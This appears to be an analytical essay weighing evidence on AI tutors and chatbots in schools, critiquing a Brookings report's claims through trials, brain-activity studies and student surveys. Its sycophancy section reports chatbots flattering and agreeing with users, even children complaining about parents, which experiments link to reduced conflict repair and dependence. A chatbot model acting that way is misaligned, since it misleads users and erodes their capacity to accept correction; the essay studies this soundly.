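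Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. They also participated less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. In the conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, the researchers estimate that students who were the first in their families to attend college lost more than twice as much as other students.

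This seems to contradict the claim that narrow use brings the benefits, because the assistant drew on instructor-approved material and was part of the course. But it gave direct answers by default, much like the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment, and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent asked for comments on their own work.

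That explanation deserves little weight, because few students used the tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15 percent of students with access ever tried the assistant, and 40 percent of those had a single session. If those users accounted for the entire 0.29 drop, they would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the finding lacks face validity, and the arithmetic supports that view.

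The drop could still be real if access changed courses in some other way. Instructors might have put less effort into their online activities once students had an assistant, or students might have taken its arrival as permission to use other chatbots. The drop could also be chance, since the researchers assigned only 30 instructors, and two groups of 15 can easily differ in how they teach. Because each instructor awards the final grades and there was no common exam, we can't tell whether students learned less or the instructors with the assistant happened to grade more strictly.

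The university built the tool and employs the researchers. Provost Jennifer King Rice, who requested the study and co-wrote the paper, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings". Maryland has held off on offering the assistant to the whole campus. The university deserves some credit for publishing bad results about its own product, but that does not make the estimate more reliable.

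A trial at a larger group of universities found the opposite in November. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own ways of using AI in class. The researchers compared how results changed from past years in those classes and in classes without the new designs. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The outcome measure was also better than Maryland's, because most students took supervised exams in person with pen and paper, where they could not get help from a chatbot. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also reports gains, from an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor.

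None of these students were children. Brookings doesn't accept adults' success with AI as evidence about children, so accepting Maryland's lower grades as evidence that AI harms children would be inconsistent.

### How well the distinction predicts results

The table compares the main trials by three features of how students used AI.

| Trial | Material tied to the course | Adult set the session | Tool held back answers | Result |
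|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Rarely | 0.37 standard deviations lower |

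All the trials had course material, so it cannot explain why some found gains and others losses. In every row of the table, students did worse if the tool gave answers freely, and as well as the comparison group or better if it held them back. There are only five rows, and the Maryland one is doubtful, but the pattern suggests that Brookings's definition puts too much weight on vetted content and too little on whether the student still has to do the work.

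A defender of Brookings could reasonably reply that Maryland's assistant was never narrow, since most instructors switched it on without teaching with it. But the tool was closed and drew on approved course material, so few people would have said this beforehand.

Holding back answers doesn't predict how much students gain. The guarded tutor in Turkey, Khanmigo in Tennessee and Gemini in Sierra Leone all held back answers, but their results ranged from no gain to a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the difference may be because teachers in Sierra Leone made the conversation with the chatbot part of the lesson, whereas students in Tennessee could finish a session without starting one. The quality of ordinary lessons probably matters too, because it is easier to improve on teaching where qualified teachers are scarce, as in Sierra Leone.

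Results from other school trials are also mostly positive, with reservations. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial in which British students revised for GCSE science, national exams that most take at 16, either with an AI tutor called Medly or as usual. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the other group 11.39, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 929 students took the first test and only 644 took the last, and more of the comparison group dropped out. If the keenest students in that group left, the estimated effect is too high. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial at 11 schools in Ghana, where two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, raised growth in scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

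Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November update of the earlier review, counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, but the reviewers warn against generalizing from these findings to American schools as a whole. The evidence on premise 1 is now better than when Brookings wrote. Narrow use can help children learn mathematics, though the gains vary and often depend on a teacher as much as on the software.

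The trials provide much less evidence for premise 2, that the risks come from wide use. The plain chatbot group in Turkey is the only group of children here that researchers gave an open chatbot and then tested without it. Even those students used it in class, for one subject, on problems their school had chosen. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues that also found a "learning penalty" from general-purpose AI, but most of the other evidence comes from correlational studies, brain-activity studies and interviews.

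Wide use is hard to test in a trial because most children already have access to general chatbots. A student in a comparison class can go home and open ChatGPT, so researchers who add a tutor at school measure what it adds to the chatbots students already use. To measure the effect of wide use, they would have to persuade some families to keep their children off general chatbots for months, then compare those children with others who carried on as before.

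## How AI use could harm thinking, relationships and trust

Brookings's fourth premise is that AI damages capacities and relationships that children need to benefit from it. Researchers have run very few trials of unguided chatbot use, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews, surveys and laboratory experiments, many of them with adults.

### The feedback loop

Brookings explains the harm to thinking as a loop, which runs roughly as follows.

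1. A student gives a task to an AI tool.
2. The student's grades hold or rise, and the work takes less time.
3. The student puts less effort into the next task and gives more of it to the tool.
4. The student comes to depend on the tool.
5. The student's thinking skills weaken for lack of practice.

Brookings attributes this account to the people it interviewed, calling it "what study participants view as a straightforward progression". News coverage tended to drop the attribution. For example, Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, described the loop as "leading to a measurable decline in critical thinking skills", although the task force did not measure any decline.

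In a sentence quoted in Audacy's *Study: AI basically makes kids dumber*, Brookings blames not only AI but also people's liking for shortcuts and the "transactional nature of schooling", in which students complete assignments in exchange for grades. It describes many students as in "passenger mode", attending school but doing the bare minimum. Such students existed before ChatGPT, so some of what teachers now attribute to AI is presumably older disengagement.

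Some evidence supports the steps in which effort falls and learning suffers. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts its problems to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they remembered. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the cause, although the tutor's records probably don't show which students were using it. Similarly, in the Turkish trial, students with a plain chatbot did better in practice and worse on the exam. But remembering less from one course doesn't show that students think less well in general, which is the last step.

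*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a loop driven by lost ability rather than by grades: students who keep delegating their thinking may become less able to work alone, which gives them more reason to delegate. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics for the paper, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

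Grading supervised work can weaken the loop if students rely on AI because it gets them good grades. But if they can no longer manage without it, a supervised exam will expose the problem without solving it. Choudhuri and colleagues propose the loop only as a possibility. They did find that students further along in their studies were not automatically more responsible users, which is a reason to doubt that children will grow out of the habit.

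### Offloading, decline and stunting

The Brookings report used two terms for this harm, cognitive offloading and cognitive decline. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Cognitive decline means losing an ability one used to have, usually in old age. The authors chose these terms because participants described their experiences that way. In the Brookings commentary of May 19, 2026, Winthrop argued that neither term adequately describes the risk and replaced them with cognitive stunting, meaning thinking skills that never develop because AI did the tasks the child would have practiced on.

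Winthrop objects to the term "offloading" because people have always offloaded tasks, mostly to their benefit. Her distant ancestors were surely better at foraging, for example, but she doesn't need to know how because she can buy food in a grocery store. She also objects to "decline" because children are still building their abilities and can't lose what they don't yet have. She compares learning to think to learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody does by having someone else pedal.

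Calculator use illustrates what the new term adds. An engineer who divides with a calculator is offloading a skill they already have, but a seven-year-old who uses one for every sum may never learn to add. Schools have mostly handled this by teaching arithmetic before allowing calculators.

Roy Lee, who runs the AI startup Cluely, takes the same example as a reason to worry less. In a manifesto that Roytburg quotes, he points out that people once regarded calculators, spellcheck and Google as cheating too. The Brookings report counters that AI "turbocharges" offloading because it can do work that used to require human thought. This seems right, because a student with a calculator still has to work out what to divide by what, whereas a chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and write up the answer.

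The calculator example also shows a gap in Winthrop's idea of stunting. Most people today can't work out a square root by hand, but hardly anyone would call them stunted. Lacking a skill counts as stunting only if the skill is still worth having, which is a judgment about what children should learn. The case is strong for critical thinking, Winthrop's main example, because people need it to check what AI produces, but it is weaker for neat handwriting.

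A 15-year-old who already writes well is harder to classify. If she has ChatGPT write one history essay so that she can study for a chemistry test, she is offloading and probably loses little. If she does this all year, she may lose some fluency, which is closer to decline. She also misses a year of improvement, which is stunting, because even a good writer at 15 can still get much better. Winthrop's term therefore doesn't fully replace the older ones, and a student's age is a poor guide to when AI is safe. A teacher would need to know which parts of the task the student can already do.

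Stunting would satisfy the fourth premise, because a child who never learned to weigh an argument can't judge a chatbot's answers. It also makes the premise harder to test, because a study of adults, who learned to read and write before they had chatbots, can detect offloading or decline but not stunting.

### Winthrop's proposal to measure stunting

Winthrop wants to track children's thinking as pediatricians track their growth. American doctors have routinely compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977. A low reading is a reason for the doctor to look further, not a diagnosis. Winthrop suggests that Congress hold hearings and request studies on whether a similar system could work for thinking.

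In the Brookings commentary, Winthrop names some existing tools that might serve. The NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the National Institutes of Health, has norms for people from age 7 to over 85 and a companion version for children from 3 to 6. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows more than 10,000 young people and aims to establish standards for normal brain development. She leaves open whether these are enough.

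They probably aren't. The Toolbox's cognitive tests cover basic abilities such as attention, working memory and vocabulary, and a child could do well on all of them without being able to find the weak step in an argument. The ABCD study recruited nine- and ten-year-olds between 2016 and 2018, so its participants were teenagers when ChatGPT came out, and most are now adults. They could serve as a comparison group who spent their childhood without chatbots, but studying them can't show what happens to a child who has had one since first grade.

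The norms would also have to stay fixed, because a test that compared each child with others of the same age would miss a decline in reasoning shared by most children. Researchers couldn't tell from a low score alone what had caused it. Winthrop acknowledges that social media and a lack of sleep or exercise could contribute, so researchers would need good records of how each child used AI. Measurement is still worth starting soon, because a baseline becomes harder to establish as more children grow up with chatbots. Without a baseline, people ten years from now will still be relying on teachers' memories of earlier classes.

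### The evidence on thinking

Winthrop supports the idea of stunting with a survey and an experiment on brain activity, neither of which was about children. For the survey, *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School recruited participants in the United Kingdom through social media and analyzed 666 responses. People who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, and younger participants used AI more and scored lower than older ones. But the youngest group, aged 17 to 25, had only 110 people, and almost half of the whole sample held doctorates, so the sample doesn't represent the British public or school students.

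Gerlich's critical thinking scores come from self-ratings rather than a test. In the published questionnaire, people rate their own habits and confidence, such as how often they compare several sources. Four of the eight critical thinking questions are about whether they question or check information connected with AI tools, so someone who trusts AI will score low partly because of how Gerlich measured critical thinking. The questionnaire also gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples of AI tools, so a respondent might have been thinking of Netflix's recommendations when answering.

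The figures are inconsistent too. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Both figures appear in the version corrected in September 2025, without an explanation. Neither could establish that AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike checking sources may turn to AI for that reason. Gerlich acknowledges the problems with self-reports and sampling, and calls for experiments that could test causation.

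The study of brain activity was an experiment, so it is better evidence of causes. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. According to The Decoder, most were college students from five Boston-area universities, and they had 20 minutes for each essay. Each group of 18 worked under the same condition for three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how far activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

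Eighteen participants completed a fourth session, in which they switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone showed reduced brain connectivity in some frequency bands. Those who had written alone and now used ChatGPT showed better recall. These results fit Winthrop's advice that children should learn to think before they learn to prompt, but the sample was very small and participants were writing on topics they had seen before.

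Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also found that its results section and discussion are inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They add that weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. Their most damaging point is that people in the search engine group also relied on a tool, yet could quote their essays about as well as people who had used no tool. If relying on tools generally built up a "cognitive debt", as Kosmyna and colleagues call it, the search engine group should have shown some of it.

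It is easy to believe that ChatGPT users struggled to quote their essays, since people remember little of a text they didn't write. Teachers in the Brookings study used the term "digital amnesia" for a similar problem, in which students can't recall work they have just handed in. This means the assignment taught them little, which is a real loss, but not that their memories have become worse.

Winthrop claims more than the experiment can support. In the Brookings commentary, she writes that the ChatGPT essays were of lower quality and reflected, among other things, "increased vulnerability to manipulation". Kosmyna and colleagues studied brain activity, the essays, recall and the sense of ownership, none of which measures vulnerability to manipulation. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance itself. An editor's note says that a generative AI tool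 helped find sources for the commentary, which is about outsourced thinking, and that a person checked the tool's output.

Winthrop also cites *A Systematic Review of Generative AI in K–12* (2025), in which researchers at Hunan University reviewed 84 peer-reviewed studies of learners aged 3 to 18. They included only studies of actual teaching or learning with generative AI and left out surveys of attitudes alone. They list benefits including deeper knowledge and stronger engagement, and risks including over-reliance, reduced originality and loss of motivation.

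Winthrop fairly uses the review as evidence that AI can support learning. The review is less informative about harm from wide use, because adults seem to have arranged most of the activities. The reviewers also combined qualitative and quantitative studies and did not estimate an average effect. They call for long-term research, which would be needed to find out whether a child who relies on AI at age 8 reasons less well at 14.

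No study that Winthrop cites follows children who use chatbots freely and later tests their reasoning, so the claim that chatbots stunt children's thinking is still a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, because children learn skills by practicing them, but nobody knows how much practice they are losing or how much they can lose before it matters.

### Chatbots that agree with everything

Children may also miss out on social practice because chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, a tendency called sycophancy. In NPR's story on the report, Winthrop gives the example of a child who complains to a chatbot about having to wash the dishes and says, "I hate my parents." The chatbot will probably reply that the child is right and misunderstood. A friend is more likely to say that washing dishes is normal and that everyone has to do it. The friend's answer is less comforting, but it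 tells the child how other families live and provides some practice in hearing disagreement. One member of the Delphi panel said that people learn empathy "when we misunderstand and recover".

Winthrop told Vilcarino that children who get used to constant praise may become unable to take feedback, which she considers central to teaching and learning. This connects sycophancy to the fourth premise, because a student who can't accept correction will learn little from a teacher or a good AI tutor.

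Experiments support the first part of this account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared the effects of sycophantic and less sycophantic AI on people considering a conflict with someone else. Those who received the sycophantic responses were less willing to try to repair the conflict. The researchers found a possible reason, which is that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The chatbot in Winthrop's example also never asks how the parents see the matter.

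Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. Flattery could create a loop like the one for homework, in which an immediate reward brings the user back. But the participants were adults, and the experiments measured their intentions soon after they read or received advice. The experiments don't show whether a year of such conversations would make a 12-year-old worse at settling arguments.

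The experiments also count against describing the technology as "inherently sycophantic", as NPR does, because the researchers had a version that flattered people less. A company could build a chatbot that tells the child washing dishes is normal. The child would still miss out on having a friend who gets annoyed, but Winthrop's objection would be much weaker.

Brookings's interviews don't establish how common emotional harm from chatbots is. Nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's influence on students' well-being, but only 7 percent of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots, according to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*. The researchers thought it equally possible that students are not emotionally dependent on AI or that they lack the self-awareness to notice. The second explanation may be true of some students, but interviews can't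 test it because students who don't notice harm wouldn't report it.

### AI companions and loneliness

Even ordinary ChatGPT becomes an AI companion when a teenager confides in it. The Brookings slides cite a Common Sense Media survey in which one in three American teenagers said they liked talking to an AI friend at least as much as to a human. Winthrop has said that young people who spend a lot of time with companions are "de-skilling" in basic human interaction. The word implies that they are losing skills they once had, an idea she later rejected when it was applied to thinking.

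In Roytburg's account of the report, the most serious case is that of a teenage boy who died by suicide after intense emotional exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion platform. The case led to a lawsuit. A single death can justify safeguards, but one case isn't enough to establish how companion chatbots affect most users.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), a November article for 404 Media, reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

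The link with loneliness could arise because time with an AI companion replaces time with friends, or because lonely people turn to a companion when they have nobody else to talk to. Something else, such as anxiety or a recent change of school, could also lead to both. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to see which came first, or randomly assign some people to use a companion.

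The survey makes it unlikely that companions have completely replaced friends for most users. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used a companion, they would make up only 7 points of the 33 percent who did. So at least 26 points, or nearly four in five companion users, also had a close friend they saw in person. They may still have spent less time with that friend than they otherwise would have.

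The Russian newspaper Век, in *Исследование* (2026), reports that close friendships with in-person contact were more strongly linked to well-being than friendships that were only online. Digital communication more often added to face-to-face relationships than displaced them. These findings are mildly reassuring about technology in general, but they may not apply to AI companions, which, unlike human friends online, don't usually get busy, bored or offended. The survey also left out children under 15, who have had less time to learn how friendships work and may respond differently.

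### Trust between teachers and students

AI can weaken trust even when nobody has used it. Winthrop told Vilcarino that teachers doubt whether students are doing their own work, while students doubt whether teachers are grading that work or writing their own assignments. Neither side can easily check. *PAUSE* describes research from 2023 in which AI made email replies more polished and positive, but recipients who suspected it had been used trusted the sender less. A student who receives an unusually warm and well-written comment on an essay may also suspect AI, even if the teacher wrote the comment without it.

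Piedmont Exedra reports that 16 percent of teachers in Brookings's interviews called the erosion of trust "a significant concern". Brookings has no comparable figure from before ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how far trust has fallen. Teachers had reasons to doubt homework then too, since students could copy from a friend or an older sibling. The Brookings slides also list two opposite worries. One is that students will trust AI over people, and the other is a cynicism in which, in a teacher's words, "no one trusts anything or anyone".

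A teacher's distrust is not always harmful. If a third of a class used a chatbot for an essay, the teacher would be right not to trust everyone. But the teacher can't tell which students did, so honest students fall under suspicion too, which gives them less reason to be honest next time. One teacher in the study asked what purpose students have to learn if they can get credit for something a machine produced.

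The fourth premise is more plausible for trust than for thinking, though there is just as little evidence for it. Distrust can develop within a term and doesn't depend on any theory of how children's minds develop. It can also affect students who never use AI.

Teachers can address students' doubts about AI use more easily than students can address teachers' doubts. According to Piedmont Exedra, students trust teachers less when teachers use AI for lesson plans and assignments without being open about it, so a teacher can avoid some of the damage by saying what AI produced. Disclosure works better for worksheets than for grading, because students who dislike automated feedback will still dislike it when they know about it. A student can't reassure a teacher by saying "I wrote this myself", because that is the claim the teacher doubts. The teacher can ask the student to explain the essay in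 person, but at five minutes per student, a class of 30 would take two and a half hours.

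## What the surveys mean when they say students and teachers use AI

The number of children these harms could reach depends on how children use AI now. Brookings's third premise is that this use is largely "wide", meaning open-ended and unguided. News stories report the verdict alongside surveys in which more than four in five American teachers and high school students use AI. In the best known of those surveys, students count as users whether they asked ChatGPT one question all year or talk to it every night.

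### Any use, personal use and use for school

That survey comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on privacy and civil rights in technology. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) covers 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, and 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12. They answered online between June and August 2025, mostly about the school year that had just ended. Eighty-five percent of teachers, 86 percent of students and 75 percent of parents said they had used AI.

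The 86 percent figure for students combines personal and school use. In the CDT table, 73 percent of students had used AI for personal reasons and 50 percent for school. The trade publication MeriTalk correctly reported the school figure. If the 86 percent covers everyone who used AI for either reason, 37 percent of students used it for both, 36 percent only for personal reasons and 13 percent only for school. In that case, about four in ten student users had not used AI for school.

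The table labels the two kinds of use only "School/Work" and "Personal", so a student who asks ChatGPT at home to explain a chemistry problem might choose either.

The teachers' figure, by contrast, counts every teacher who reported at least one use of AI in class. CDT gave teachers a list of ways to use AI and asked whether each "was used in your class" during the year. The most common answer was developing curriculum and content, at 69 percent, followed by student engagement at 50 percent. The list also includes adaptive testing and remote proctoring, in which software watches students as they take a test. Schools had both before ChatGPT, and neither requires generative AI, the only kind the Brookings report covers.

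A teacher who had AI draft one quiz in October counts toward the 85 percent, even if no student in the class ever used a chatbot. About a third of teachers reported two uses or fewer, and 24 percent said that AI had been added automatically to a tool they already had. The figure shows that AI has reached teachers' work, but it provides almost no evidence of how widely children use it.

Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, found in July 2026 that 84 percent of 1,019 educators had used AI tools. This is nearly the same as the earlier figure, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm it. Only 626 of the educators were classroom teachers, and the 84 percent isn't limited to use in class.

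### How precise the CDT figures are

Sampling error is how much a result would vary by chance between random samples of the same size. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 86 percent figure from CDT's 1,030 students, the margin is about 2 points in either direction. For the teachers' 85 percent, it is about 2.5 points. It is about 3 points for the 50 percent of students who used AI for school, because the margin is widest for shares near one half.

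The formula assumes a random sample, but CDT filled quotas so that its respondents would match the country on selected characteristics. Quotas can produce the right mix of boys and girls, but the boys who respond may still differ from other boys. Teenagers who answer online surveys may well use AI more than those who don't, and surveying more of them would not correct for that.

The sample seems to include too many students with disabilities. Of the 1,030 students, 394, or 38 percent, had an individualized education program or a 504 plan, the two formal support plans that American schools give these students. The national share is closer to one in five. Students with a plan were also more likely to have back-and-forth conversations with AI at least once a week (50 percent, compared with 30 percent of other students). CDT's overall figure for weekly conversations is 38 percent, but it would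 be about 34 percent if one in five students in the sample had a plan. That 4-point difference is larger than the sampling error, which doesn't account for an unrepresentative sample.

### Heavier use and reported harm

CDT found that harms are more common where schools use AI more. Laird and colleagues sorted students into three groups of similar size by how many ways their school used AI in class: none or one, two or three, and four to six. In the lowest group, 16 percent had heard of a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) that showed someone connected with their school, compared with 61 percent in the highest. Between the same two groups, the share who said that they or a friend had used AI as a companion rose from about a quarter to about 60 percent, and the share who said the same of a romantic relationship with AI rose from 9 to 32 percent. Among teachers who used AI in seven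 to ten ways, 28 percent reported a large data breach at their school, compared with 18 percent of those who used it in two ways or fewer.

"Heavier" use here means more kinds of use, not more time. A school where students spend an hour a day with an AI mathematics tutor and use AI for nothing else would fall in the lowest group, while a school that tried five tools once each would fall in the highest.

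CDT's introduction lists risks that "increase the more that a school uses AI", but the survey can't show that the use causes the risks, because the same person reported both. A student who is interested in AI will notice more of it in class and also hear about more deepfakes. Some people also tend to answer yes to any list of questions. School size could matter too, since a school with 3,000 students probably buys more software than one with 300 and has ten times as many people who might make a deepfake.

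The data breaches are the clearest sign that something other than AI use is involved. Breaches rise with the number of ways an individual teacher uses AI, but one teacher who has AI write quizzes and grade homework can hardly make hackers much more likely to steal the district's records. Larger districts, or teachers who pay closer attention to technology, would explain the pattern better.

Some of the link could still be causal. Among students who have personal conversations with AI, 31 percent do so on a device, tool or program from their school, so a school that provides more AI may also be providing some of the companions. To find out, researchers would need to follow schools before and after they adopt AI and compare them with similar schools that don't.

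### "They or a friend of theirs"

In the same survey's table, 42 percent of students said that "they or a friend of theirs" had used AI as a friend or companion, and 19 percent said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with it. The press release, Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, uses the broader phrase "they or someone they know".

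This wording can make a rare behavior look common. If one boy has an AI girlfriend and five classmates know about it, all six students can truthfully answer yes. Suppose each student answers for four people, themselves and three friends, and a share p of all students engages in the behavior. If friends are no more alike than strangers, the share answering yes is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A p of 13 percent is then enough to produce the 42 percent for companions, and a p of 5 percent is enough to produce the 19 percent for romance.

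The real shares could be higher than this. Friends tend to resemble one another, and students don't know everything their friends do, especially about romance, so fewer of the yes answers come from friends alone. The shares could also be lower if students had more than three friends in mind. From CDT's figures, we can say only that at most 42 percent of students had an AI companion and at most 19 percent had a romantic one.

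Asking teenagers about their own use gives a better idea. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked Americans aged 13 to 17 what they themselves had ever done with a chatbot. Twelve percent said they had sought emotional support or advice, and 16 percent said they had had casual conversations. Neither is quite the same as having a companion, but these results suggest that the true figure is closer to 13 percent than to 42.

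The same problem affects CDT's evidence on homework. According to the table, 53 percent of students said they or a friend had used AI for help with an assignment without the teacher's permission. Because the figure includes friends' use, it is not direct evidence of unguided use by the students surveyed.

### The College Board's 84 percent

The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT college entrance exam, surveyed about 600 American high school students in each of four months in early 2025. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share using generative AI for schoolwork rose from 79 percent in January to 84 percent in May. That share includes everyone who answered "often," "sometimes" or "rarely" rather than "never" when asked, "How frequently do you use generative AI tools for schoolwork?"

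In May, 57 percent of students chose "often" or "sometimes", and another 27 percent used AI only rarely. The share choosing "often" or "sometimes" varied between 52 and 61 percent across the four surveys and was higher earlier in the spring than in May, which makes the growth less certain. The rise from 79 to 84 percent is only just larger than the 4.4 points that chance could produce between two random samples of this size. More students may have tried AI by May, but there is no clear sign that they were using it more often.

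About half of the students who used AI for schoolwork did so to brainstorm, to edit or revise essays, or to research and find sources. The College Board's summary applies this figure to all high school students, but the chart covers only AI users, so the share of all students is closer to 42 percent. About 9 percent of students chose all four of the most common purposes, the fourth being to get explanations of complex topics. This may be a sign of over-reliance, as the College Board suggests, but a student who did each of these things only once would also have chosen all four, and asking AI to explain a topic is quite different from asking it to write an essay.

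A second College Board brief, *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes* (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025), combines the four surveys to compare groups of students. It found that 65 percent of Black and Hispanic students used AI for schoolwork often or sometimes, compared with 58 percent of Asian and 55 percent of white students. So did 59 percent of students with mostly As and Bs, compared with 53 percent of those with mostly Bs and Cs. This doesn't fit the idea that AI mainly attracts struggling students, although better students may also get more from it, or may get better grades because of it.

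The brief compares private and public schools on access to AI and rules about it, not on use. Among teachers of Advanced Placement (AP) courses, 70 percent at private schools and 50 percent at public schools said that students and teachers could reach AI tools on the school network. Public school teachers were also more likely to say that their school allowed AI but had no policy on it (38 percent, compared with 15 percent at private schools).

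### Two figures of 69 percent

The figures in the College Board's first brief come from an October 2024 survey that asked about 1,000 students, "When do you think AI is most helpful?" Students could choose several answers; 69 percent chose "when I need information" and 54 percent chose "when I have questions that need to be answered." Education Week, citing the College Board, reported that 69 percent of high school students regularly use AI to find information and 54 percent use it to answer questions, but the survey question didn't measure regular use.

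These are opinions about what AI is good for, and a student who has never used a chatbot can still think AI is most helpful for finding information. Adair and colleagues also point out that the question didn't specify generative AI or schoolwork.

The College Board's other 69 percent figure does measure use. In May 2025, the College Board asked students which generative AI tools they had used for assignments or homework, and 69 percent chose ChatGPT. This is the figure in the College Board's release. It comes from a different question than the first 69 percent, put to a different group of students seven months later.

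The first brief makes a questionable comparison of its own with the ChatGPT figure. It describes steep growth from 13 percent of teenagers in the fall of 2023 to 26 percent a year later and 69 percent in May 2025, but the first two figures are Pew's and the last is the College Board's. When Pew asked again about schoolwork in the fall of 2025, 54 percent of teenagers said they used a chatbot of any kind for it. ChatGPT use is unlikely to have fallen that much over one summer, so much of the jump from 26 to 69 percent probably came from switching surveys.

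Pew's own figures don't show an exact doubling either. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the new 54 percent with the 26 percent from 2024, but the earlier question covered only ChatGPT, so some of the difference comes from students who use Copilot or another chatbot.

### Why Pew found fewer users

Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and one parent of each between September 25 and October 9, 2025. Sixty-four percent of the teenagers used chatbots, and 54 percent had used them for help with schoolwork. The schoolwork figure is 30 points below the College Board's, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain.

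One difference is the order of the questions. Pew first asked teenagers whether they had heard of AI chatbots, then whether they had ever used one, and then whether they had used one for schoolwork. The first two questions screened out 36 percent as nonusers. The College Board asked directly how often students used generative AI, which assumes some use and makes "rarely" an easy answer for a student who tried it once.

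The surveys also covered different tools. Pew gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples of chatbots, while the College Board's list included Grammarly, which corrects writing, and Duolingo, which teaches languages. A student who lets Grammarly fix commas may count as a user in the College Board's survey but not in Pew's. Pew's respondents were also younger on average, since they included some 13-year-olds still in middle school.

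Pew's sample is the best of the three. The polling company Ipsos recruited the families at random, mainly by mailing address, and gave internet access to those who lacked it. Pew's margin of error of 3.3 points also accounts for weighting, unlike the simple formula used above for CDT. But the overall response rate was only 1.2 percent. About 8 percent of the people Ipsos approached joined the panel, 33 percent of those were still active, and 45 percent of the active members invited to this survey completed it. Also, 449 parents did not agree to let Pew contact their teenager. Their children may use AI more or less than the teenagers surveyed, and weighting can only partly correct for that.

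Pew's most useful question is how much schoolwork teenagers do with a chatbot's help. Three percent said all or almost all of it, 7 percent said most, 21 percent said some and 23 percent said a little, while 45 percent had not used chatbots for schoolwork. So one teenager in ten does most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. That is still many children, but far fewer than the 84 percent in the College Board's headline.

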